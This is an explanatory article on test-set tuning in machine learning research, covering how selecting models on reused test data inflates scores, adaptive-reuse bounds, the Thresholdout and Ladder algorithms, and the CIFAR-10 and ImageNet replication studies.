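# Tuning hyperparameters and design choices on the test set in machine learning papers

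## What it means to tune on the test set

Machine learning fits a model, a function with many adjustable parameters, to a collection of examples. If the task is to recognise photographs, the examples are images with labels such as "frog" or "truck", and performance is usually measured by accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly. Researchers want to know the model's true accuracy, which is the accuracy it would have on unlimited new data from the same source. Accuracy on the examples used to fit the model is a poor estimate of this, because a large model can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled data, the test set, and measure the model's accuracy there.

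Researchers need a third portion of data, besides the training and test sets, to choose hyperparameters. These are settings that are fixed before training rather than learned during it, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) or the number of training steps. To choose them, a researcher trains several models with different settings and compares them on labelled data. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) takes as standard a three-way split, in which researchers fit each model on the training set, choose between the models using the validation set, and score the chosen model once on the test set.

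The rule that a test set should be used only once has a statistical basis. If the model is final before anyone looks at the test data, its chance of getting any given test example right equals its true accuracy. The test score is then an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n for n test examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) points out that one fresh sample can even be used to evaluate k models, provided that none of them depends on it, because the largest error among them grows only as √(log k / n). The guarantee fails when somebody picks a model because it did well on these particular examples, since part of its score is then luck in which examples were drawn, and a reader cannot tell which part.

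Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook, which Hardt and Recht quote, warned against what it called "training on the testing data", and Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman later advised keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. Researchers nevertheless published their test sets online for anyone to reuse, as Hardt recounts in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and popular ones have been used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

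### Four practices

Test-set tuning means choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints or designs by their score on the same data used for the reported result. Leech and colleagues (2024) list the practice in their catalogue *Questionable practices in machine learning*. It takes several forms, some riskier than others.

Choosing hyperparameters by their test scores is the best-known form of tuning on the test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), which also reports controlled experiments on the effect, gives two reasons to distinguish this from training on the test data, even though a hyperparameter is arguably just one more parameter. A learning rate acts on the whole model at once, which leaves little room to fit individual test examples, and people usually try only a handful of settings.

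Choosing a checkpoint by its test score is a less obvious way to tune on the test set. Training programs save copies of the model, called checkpoints, often after every epoch (one pass through the training data), and accuracy varies from one copy to the next. A researcher who keeps the copy with the highest test score has selected among dozens of models, even though it felt like running a single experiment.

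Researchers can also tune the random seed, which fixes the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data. A good learning rate may well help on the next dataset, but there is no reason to expect that of a lucky seed, so choosing one on the test set does almost nothing except improve the reported score. Fregonara and colleagues report that Picard (2021) tried up to 10,000 seeds on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy typically varied little between seeds, but unusually good or bad seeds were easy to find.

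Redesigning a method after seeing test results is the hardest form of test-set tuning to audit, because no list of candidates exists. A researcher gets a disappointing score, changes the architecture, and tests again. This also happens across research groups. *The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 paper on how benchmarks shape the field, describes researchers taking inspiration from published models whose inventors presumably tried many models on the test set and reported only the best. Each new model then depends on earlier test scores. This is called adaptive reuse, and the bias it causes can in theory grow much faster than the bias from choosing once from a fixed list.

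All of this differs from contamination, in which test examples enter the training data and the model can learn the answers directly.

### Where it happens in published work

Test-set tuning can happen even when benchmark organisers withhold the official test labels, as they often do. Fregonara and colleagues document that researchers instead use the labelled split they do have, both to choose settings and to report results. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 image categories, that is the validation split. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it is the development split, another name for validation data. If a paper reports its main result on a split, that split is its test set, even if the paper calls it a "validation" split.

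The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, shows how routine this is. The script, *main.py*, loads only a training folder and a validation folder. By default it trains for 90 epochs. After each epoch, it scores the model on the validation images, prints the result under the heading "Test:", and, if the accuracy beats the previous best, copies the checkpoint to a file named model_best.pth.tar. That file's reported accuracy is therefore the best of 90 scores on the same images used to select it. The inflation is probably slight, since the learning rate falls tenfold every 30 epochs and the checkpoints likely to score best come late in training and closely resemble each other.

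DeiT, an image classifier from 2021, is a weaker case. Fregonara and colleagues found that its code labels ImageNet's validation split the "test" set in printed messages and metric names, as does the code of two related models, BEiT and MAE. This shows that the split serves as a test set, but not that anyone chose a model on it.

In *BERT*, the paper on Google's language model of the same name, Devlin, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried four learning rates for each GLUE task and kept the one that did best on the development split, which served as validation data. Training the larger of their two models was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran several restarts with different seeds and again kept the best on the development split. For the headline GLUE scores, they followed the textbook procedure of making one submission per model size to the official server, which holds the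 hidden labels. Fregonara and colleagues list BERT among the cases where choosing and reporting share the same labels. That is too harsh on the headline table but fairer to the ablations, the experiments that remove or resize one component at a time, because those do report development scores. The comparison of model sizes, though, averages five restarts rather than reporting the best seed.

Development and test splits can differ in difficulty by more than tuning adds, so the difference between their scores does not show how much tuning inflated a result. The BERT results are an example. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, Devlin and colleagues set a decision threshold to maximise the development score, yet the model scored 81.9 on the development set and 83.1 on the hidden test set. On a task of finding names in text, they chose hyperparameters on the development split, and the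 large model scored 96.6 on that split and 92.8 on the test set. ELMo, an older system, had dropped by a similar amount, from 95.7 to 92.2.

RoBERTa, a retrained and better-tuned BERT, is a clearer example. In their first GLUE setting, Liu, Ott, Goyal and colleagues (2019) searched two batch sizes and three learning rates per task, trained for ten epochs, and picked the checkpoint by its development score (early stopping). They chose the hyperparameters and the checkpoint on the same development split they used to report results. They did not select the seed this way, since they reported the median over five seeds. They also submitted ensembles of five to seven models per task to the GLUE server, which scored them on the hidden labels.

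Later papers in this line vary in how much they select. *Token Dropping for Efficient BERT Pretraining* (2022) first tried 35 combinations of learning rate and training length on a baseline BERT and narrowed these to four for each GLUE task. It then ran every competing model with all four and took the best validation result, so each score is the best of four, with the same number of tries for every method. *Shatter* (2021) disclosed something closer to seed picking. Its development scores varied at random by about 0.25 points on the large GLUE tasks and by up to 2 points on the small ones, and whenever a task came out below average, it was run again and a better run was reported. If scores follow a bell curve, reporting only above-average runs raises the expected score by about 0.8 standard deviations. The paper also noted that one version of its model beat another on the development split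 but was only marginally ahead on the test set. Selection noise would produce that pattern, though it isn't the only possible cause.

### How much selection alone can add

The size of the bias is easy to work out in a simple case. Take 100 models that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and score them on 10,000 test examples. Each score is an average of 10,000 right-or-wrong marks, so its standard error is

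√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

Most of the scores will fall between 89.4% and 90.6%. If the models' errors are independent, the largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the centre, which here is 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 points. A paper that reports only the highest score would therefore report about 90.75% on average, although no model in the pool has a true accuracy above 90%. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error is 0.95 points and the expected best score is about 92.4%.

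The same formula gives the expected inflation, in percentage points, for other pools and test sets, always with 90% true accuracy and independent errors:

| Models tried | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.08 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

Test-set size affects the inflation far more than the number of tries does. With 10,000 test examples, going from 100 models to 1,000 adds 0.22 points, while cutting the test set to 1,000 examples more than triples the inflation. ImageNet's validation split has 50,000 images, which keeps the inflation small, but some GLUE tasks have far fewer than 1,000 examples. The development split of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, has 277, so a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.75 points.

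If one group reports the best of 100 models and a rival reports the only model it trained, the same calculation gives the first group a 0.75-point lead on 10,000 examples, even if its method is no better. If both report the best of 100, the inflation in their scores roughly cancels.

Two of the assumptions are pessimistic. The first is that the models are equally good, which is the worst case for a given number of independent tries. When one model is better by a wide margin, it wins on any split, and its score is barely inflated because luck played no part in the choice.

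The other assumption is independence. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, such as those with a blurred photograph or a wrong label. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that models' predictions agree much more often than their accuracies imply. Each model's deviation from 90% has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so picking the highest score gains nothing from it. If the scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, each model's own part accounts for a quarter of the variance, so its standard deviation is half of the full standard error. This halves the inflation, to about 0.38 points on 10,000 examples and 1.2 points on 1,000.

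### Why the validation score cannot stand in for the test score

The same arithmetic applies to a validation set. A researcher who follows the rules and tunes on one ends up with a validation score that is too high, which is why a separate test set is needed.

Schröder and colleagues measured that excess on 64 datasets, mostly tables of numbers and categories. They ran 250 steps of automated search for the best algorithm and its hyperparameters, repeated this 100 times per dataset, and compared the winning configuration's validation score with its score on test data not used in the search. On the larger datasets, the validation set had 500 examples. With Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, the winner's validation accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by an average of 3.3 points over 29 datasets with two classes and 2.9 points over 19 datasets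 with more than two. The median was 2.3 points in both groups, so a few datasets with large gaps pull the averages up.

These figures are roughly consistent with the simple calculation. For Adult, a census dataset where the models reached roughly 86% accuracy, the calculation gives an inflation of about 4.4 points for 250 equally good, independent models scored on 500 examples. Schröder and colleagues observed 2.2 points. The inflation fell to 1.3 points when they averaged validation scores from ten different splits of the data (ten-fold cross-validation).

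They also separated luck in the final pick from a second effect, in which the search drifts towards settings that suit the particular validation set. If that happens, settings proposed late in the search should be more overrated, on average, than settings proposed early. This difference was statistically significant on 41 of the 48 classification datasets (25 of the 29 with two classes and 16 of the 19 with more), but on only 3 of the 16 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number. The drift was modest. On Adult, the last proposals were overrated by about 0.8 points. Bayesian optimisation still found better models than random search, as judged on the test data.

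Tuning can lead to a bad choice as well as an inflated score. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) studied bad choices in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. During a search, the selected setting changes whenever a new one scores better on the validation data. Overtuning occurs when the final selection does worse on test data than an earlier one did, so stopping sooner would have given a better model. They express the loss as a fraction of the largest improvement the search had achieved over its starting point. A value of 0.1 means a tenth of the gain is gone, and a value above 1 means the final model is worse than the first one tried.

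They reanalysed published search records from seven earlier studies. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and in 70% the loss was under a tenth of the gain. In about 10% overtuning was severe, meaning the loss exceeded the gain. These shares leave out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1), because dividing by a gain near zero is meaningless. In some of the omitted runs the starting point was already the best setting and further search could only do harm, so the 10% is not a rate for all tuning. The frequency of overtuning also varied widely between studies, from almost none in one to more than half of the runs in two others.

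Overtuning is most common on small datasets. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 of these runs more closely and found that the odds of any overtuning were roughly half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation cut the odds by nearly 40% compared with a single validation split. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

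## How repeated test feedback misleads, and how to limit it

The calculation for the best of 100 models assumes that the researcher could have listed all 100 before seeing any test scores. Adaptive reuse violates that assumption, so it requires a different error bound.

For one model chosen without the test data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance of a misleading score. The probability that the accuracy on n test examples misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k such models, the chance that at least one misses by that much is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this bound as their starting point. Setting the total chance to 5% and solving for ε gives

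ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n),

which is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples. The formula grows as √(log k / n), the rate that Hardt and Recht give.

If models depend on earlier scores, the bound has to cover every model the researcher could have built in response to any sequence of scores. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so there can be up to (n + 1)^(k−1) versions of the k-th model. Replacing k with this number inside the logarithm brings the exponent outside it, so the bound grows as √(k log n / n). This is only an upper bound, but Blum and Hardt describe a strategy whose error does grow as √(k/n).

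With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, √(log k / n) is 0.026 and √(k/n) is 0.32, about twelve times as large. Increasing the number of models from 1,000 to 4,000 raises √(log k / n) by a tenth but doubles √(k/n). Both rates omit constants, so they describe how the error grows, not how many points to subtract from a score. The adaptivity gap is the part of the error that comes from adapting the model to the test set.

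### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt's strategy is an attack on a competition leaderboard. The organisers publish the test examples and hide the labels. Competitors submit lists of predicted labels, and the leaderboard shows what share of each list is correct. If there are two possible labels, a competitor can climb the leaderboard without looking at a single example:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
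2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

Suppose there are 4,000 labels and 400 random submissions. A random list is right on 50% of the labels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points, so about 200 lists are kept in step 2. Their average accuracy is 0.8 standard deviations above 50%, or 50.63%, so each is right about any given label with probability 0.5063. Out of 200 votes on a label, an average of 101.3 are correct, with a standard deviation of 7.1. By a normal approximation, the majority vote is correct for 57% of the labels. The leaderboard therefore shows 57% for a submission whose true accuracy is still 50%.

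The same calculation for other numbers of submissions shows how much the vote adds to simple selection:

| Random submissions | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Picking the best list uses the luck of one submission, while the vote adds up the luck of hundreds.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The final list was no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores is a weak defence, since the attack still works when scores are off by up to 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 labels. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places at the time.

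Many researchers try a long series of small changes, keep those that help on the test set, and combine them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who works this way. The simulation used 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, split evenly into a training set and a holdout set (another name for a test set). The analyst keeps an attribute if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and a magnitude of at least 0.01 in each. Each label is then predicted by a vote among the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations.

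This classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes should pass the filter by luck, with a typical holdout correlation of 0.015, and together 500 votes with that slight bias are right about 63% of the time. The analyst would see nothing wrong, because the two accuracies agree. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have caught the problem either, since the same data would still be used both to select attributes and to judge the classifier.

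### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the researcher and the holdout set. The researcher can use the training data freely but can only ask the algorithm about the holdout data. A question can concern any quantity that lies between 0 and 1 for each example, such as whether a model labels it correctly, and the answer estimates the average. The procedure is as follows:

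1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each question, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set. Compare the difference between them with the noisy threshold, plus a fresh draw of noise.
3. If the difference is no larger than that, return the training average unchanged.
4. If the difference is larger, return the holdout average plus noise. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
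5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

(The paper's introduction describes step 4 as returning the training average plus noise, but the pseudocode and the proof use the holdout average.)

If the threshold is 4 points and we ignore the noise, a model with 92% accuracy on the training set and 90% on the holdout set gets the answer 92%. The researcher learns only that the two figures are close. If the training accuracy is 99% instead, the answer is roughly 90%, which reveals the overfitting but uses one unit of budget.

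The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer. The researcher therefore cannot learn enough about individual examples to fit a model to their quirks. If each answer is private, the whole sequence is too, even when the researcher chooses queries based on earlier answers, although the protection weakens as answers accumulate.

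In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set. The training and holdout correlations of a pure-noise attribute rarely differ by more than 0.04, so the analyst almost always received the training value and learned almost nothing about the holdout set. Accuracy estimates could still be off by up to 0.04 because of step 3. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

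The required holdout size n grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget, which is the number of answers that may expose overfitting. Thresholdout can therefore answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the budget stays below about n². But the constants are so large that for 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they ran their simulation with looser ones.

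Large neural networks pose another difficulty, because they often reach nearly 100% accuracy on their training data. Almost every question about such a model would exceed the threshold and use up budget. But the theorem does not require the comparison value to come from the training set, so a separate validation set could supply it.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, which is easier than scoring every submission accurately. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm takes advantage of this. It computes each submission's accuracy on the hidden labels and compares it with the best score released so far. If the new accuracy is higher by more than a margin η, the Ladder releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point and a current best of 80%, a submission with 80.7% accuracy gets a score of 80%, and one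 with 81.6% gets 82%.

The proof that this works relies on counting the possible score histories. A score that must rise by at least η each time can rise only about 1/η times. If the competitor chooses each submission from past scores by a fixed rule, then a record of when the score rose, and to what values, determines every submission. With a margin of 1 point and 1,000 submissions, that record fits in about 1,900 bits, while the scores from an ordinary leaderboard with 10,000 labels could take up to 13,300 bits. The small number of possible histories limits the number of possible models, so the bound for models fixed in advance can cover all of them at once.

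Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest difference, at any point in the competition, between the released score and the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. A small margin reduces the rounding error but allows more histories. Balancing the two gives a leaderboard error that grows as

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000 this rate is 0.12, and a million submissions would raise it only to 0.13. The rate falls more slowly with n than it does for models fixed in advance, and no method could achieve a better rate than √(log k / n). With its constants included and the best choice of margin, the theorem guarantees only that the error is within about 16 percentage points for the same n and k.

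In the simulated attack the Ladder did far better than that, even though Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it by combining the lists that had raised the score. Each time the best score rises, the next random list is less likely to beat it, so only about log k lists ever do. The remaining bias was no larger than the best of k random lists would be expected to show by chance.

Organisers may not know what margin to set, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own. A new submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error, calculated from the differences between the two on each example. If exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of 10,000 examples, the margin is about 0.22 percentage points. The margin is smaller for more similar models because they have fewer such examples. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because it ignores both the adaptivity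 and the number of comparisons.

They tried this version on 1,785 submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest and recomputed Kaggle's rankings. Among the top ten, two submissions swapped places on one leaderboard and three changed order on the other, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. It is little evidence about whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the contest had hardly any to prevent, and scores on the leaderboard that competitors could see were, if anything, slightly worse than on the final one.

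### A private test set

Kaggle's usual safeguard, which is simpler than either algorithm, is to split the hidden labels into two parts. Competitors see their scores on one part, the public leaderboard, throughout the contest. Their scores on the other part, the private leaderboard, stay hidden until the contest closes and then determine the winners. The photo contest used 3,600 labels for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one.

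Nobody has seen the private scores, so submissions can't depend on them and the majority-vote attack gains nothing on the private labels. The bound for models fixed in advance therefore applies to the final ranking. For 200 finalists and 8,400 labels, with each prediction scored right or wrong, it guarantees with 95% confidence that every score is within 2.3 points of the model's true accuracy. This guarantee is much stronger than the Ladder's and needs no noise, budget or margin.

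But the public scores are still as vulnerable as before. A team that relies on them can waste months on changes that do not help, or enter the wrong model at the end. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit, which keeps k down. A contest could use the Ladder for its public leaderboard and still base prizes on private labels.

A private set also protects only once, because after the organisers publish the scores, people can build on them as they would with any ordinary test set. This matters most for benchmarks that researchers use for years, with no closing date. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, argues that attempts to restrict what data scientists do are "ill-fated" and that tools should make repeated use safe instead. But such tools, including Thresholdout and the Ladder, also depend on hidden labels, since anyone with a copy can compute exact scores as often as they like.

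The protection a test set needs also depends on the number of rounds of feedback. The majority-vote attack has only two, since the attacker can submit all the random lists in one batch before casting the vote. Scoring the two rounds on separate halves of the labels would defeat it. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) reports that, in general, splitting the data or using Thresholdout suits a small number of rounds, while adding Gaussian noise to every answer works better for a large number.

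### Where the guarantees run out

The √(k/n) error arises only when an analyst exploits the scores. Blum and Hardt observe that analysts are in effect running the Ladder by hand if they use the test set only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the previous best. Such analysts could reuse the test set many times without much harm.

Against a determined opponent, exact scores can become useless after roughly n adaptive questions, the point where √(k/n) reaches 1. Adding noise to the scores raises the limit to about n² questions, or 100 million for 10,000 examples. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise is necessary if the opponent has unlimited computing power, because such an opponent can force any method without randomness into an error above 0.1 within about n log n questions. The Ladder uses no randomness, but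 this result does not apply to it because it does not guarantee an accurate answer to every question.

Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved that no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions from a sample of n examples. In their proof, an imagined opponent knows the true distribution of the data and encrypts each question so that the method can decrypt it only for the examples in its sample. The opponent uses the answers to identify those examples, with a technique developed for tracing pirated copies of films and software, and then asks a question for which the sample is unrepresentative. Real researchers do not know the true distribution, which is why they need a test set.

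The encryption has to be unbreakable in practice, so the proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse them. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, which nobody has proved.

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it does not rule out one-way functions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem. A proof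 that P = NP would rule out one-way functions, but that question was still open when Fortnow reviewed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026).

The assumption behind the n² limit therefore still stands, but there is now less support for a stronger assumption that Steinke and Ullman use for part of their result, that some one-way functions take exponential time to reverse. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time to reverse functions in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, but this doesn't extend to one-way functions in general.

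Steinke and Ullman also proved a version of the limit that needs no cryptography and holds even against methods with unlimited computing power. For a test set of n examples, it applies when each example has on the order of n² bits, which is about 100 million bits when n is 10,000, compared with 24,576 bits in a CIFAR-10 image.

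## What new test sets and competitions show after years of reuse

In 2014 and 2015, theorists proved bounds on how badly a reused test set can mislead researchers, but those bounds don't measure how much reuse had misled them in practice. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried to measure this. CIFAR-10 was an obvious test case because its 10,000 test images had been public for nearly ten years, and the worst-case bound √(k/n) reaches 1 after 10,000 adaptively chosen models. If ordinary research came close to the worst case, CIFAR-10 scores should have lost most of their meaning by then.

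### Rebuilding two test sets

The cleanest check would be a second test set, split at random from the same pool as the first and kept secret for years. Nobody had kept one for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues instead repeated the steps that CIFAR-10's creators had followed to build a new test set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

CIFAR-10's creators started from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords, and paid students to pick out clear examples of ten classes. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and listed the 25 most common keywords for each class. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one for airplanes was "stealth_bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One team member then took the student's role and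 chose about 9,000 candidates from unused pictures under the same keywords. Another took the researcher's role and rejected unclear ones. They sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images in the original keyword proportions, leaving out near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no models on the new images until the set was complete.

A year later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the team (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built a new version of ImageNet's validation split, which most papers use for both tuning and reporting. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images for one category and selected those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is called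 its selection frequency. The grids also included original ImageNet images, so the team could measure how the originals' selection frequencies were distributed in each category. They then drew ten new images per category to match that distribution, 10,000 in all.

Every model did worse on the new images. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, as in these examples from Recht and colleagues:

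| Benchmark | Model | Original score | New score | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking of the models barely changed. A straight line predicts the new score from the original one quite well:

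CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × original − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × original − 20.2

A model that was one point better on the original CIFAR-10 test set therefore tended to be 1.69 points better on the new one. The 95% confidence intervals for the two slopes, 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, are both above 1.

### Did reuse cause the drop?

Recht and colleagues write the drop from the original score to the new score as a sum of three parts:

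- the adaptivity gap, which is the original score minus the true accuracy on the original source of images;
- the distribution gap, which is the true accuracy on the original source minus the true accuracy on the new source;
- sampling error, which is the true accuracy on the new source minus the new score.

Sampling error is too small to explain the drops. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most 1 point either way, and with 2,000 images it extends about 1.3 points for a model with 90% accuracy. The adaptivity gap and the distribution gap are harder to separate, because nobody knows any model's true accuracy on the distribution that the original test set came from.

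Recht and colleagues compared earlier and later models to test whether adaptation to the test set had caused the drop in accuracy. Researchers had seen many more test scores by the time they built the later models. If adaptation explained those models' higher scores, their lead should shrink on new images, and a plot of new accuracy against original accuracy should have a slope below 1. The lead grew instead. A Shake-Shake network, one of the strongest CIFAR-10 models of the time, beat ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on the original test set and by 7.8 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptivity was an unlikely cause of the drop.

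The argument counts against inflation that grows over time, but not against inflation that is the same for every model. If reuse had added 3 points to every original score, the fitted line would shift sideways without changing slope. Recht and colleagues concede this, and say that ruling out such uniform inflation would probably take a new test set from exactly the same source.

A slope above 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images alone can produce one. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model, meant as an illustration, in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If difficulty follows a bell curve with the same spread in both test sets, then

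Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − d,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and d measures how much harder the new images are. Fitting d to ResNet-110 alone predicts new scores of 95.3% for the PyramidNet and 72.4% for random features, close to the measured 95.5% and 73.1%. So on CIFAR-10, a slope well above 1 is what we should expect without any adaptation, and some growing inflation could hide behind it. But there is little sign of that, since the best model did slightly better than predicted.

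On ImageNet, fitting d to ResNet-152 predicts 72.8% for PNASNet and 42.9% for AlexNet on the new images. PNASNet, the newer model, scored 72.2%, and AlexNet scored 44.0%. Reuse of the original test set could have inflated newer models' scores by a point or two more than older models' scores, but a different spread of difficulty in the new images would have the same effect.

The best evidence for the distribution gap comes from two more ImageNet test sets that the team drew from the same Flickr candidates. On the set limited to images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop was 3.2 points instead of 11.8. On the set made up of the ten most frequently selected images in each category, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three sets had correct labels, yet the choice of images changed accuracy by about 14 points. A drop of 11 points on a rebuilt test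 set is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of reuse.

The accuracy drops on new test sets are still cited as evidence of overfitting to the old ones. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), a study of evaluation errors on tabular data, calls the ImageNet result evidence that "years of repeated test-set reuse had inflated the original measurements". Recht and colleagues concluded the opposite, and Roth gives no reason for disagreeing with them. Fregonara and colleagues (2026) attribute the drops largely to distribution shift. The data fit this explanation much better, although they do not rule out a constant amount of inflation.

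### A bias in the replication

The new ImageNet images were harder even though the team had carefully matched selection frequencies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that this was partly because of the matching itself.

With around ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency is only a rough estimate. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images for quality, while the new Flickr candidates were unfiltered and mostly worse. A candidate that eight out of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have a score above its true selection frequency than an ImageNet image with the same score. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that came up heads every time, the two piles look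 identical until you flip them ten more times.

In a simplified version of the problem, with n workers per image, a share n/(n + c) of the new set has the intended distribution and the rest looks like unfiltered candidates. The constant c depends on how the candidates' true frequencies are spread. With ten workers and c = 4, Engstrom and colleagues' illustrative value, 29% of the new set would look unfiltered. They also reran the matching on the original data with five workers instead of ten, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected under this explanation.

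They then collected fresh judgements from 40 workers per image. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. The fresh averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were in fact the harder ones to recognise. (Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers.)

Reweighting the new images to match the original selection frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This correction was incomplete because forty judgements are still noisy. Adjusting for the remaining bias with the jackknife, a standard statistical method, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5.

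Engstrom and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining 3.6 points came from reuse rather than other differences between the images. If those other differences also made the new images harder, reuse inflated ImageNet scores by at most about 5 points. The true figure is probably much lower. If 1,000 independent models all had a true accuracy of 76%, about the average for the ImageNet models tested, the best score among them on 50,000 images would be only about 0.6 points above their true accuracy.

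### Public and private scores on Kaggle

In Kaggle competitions, the public score minus the private score gives a more direct estimate of the adaptivity gap. The public and private labels usually come from one random split, so there is no distribution gap.

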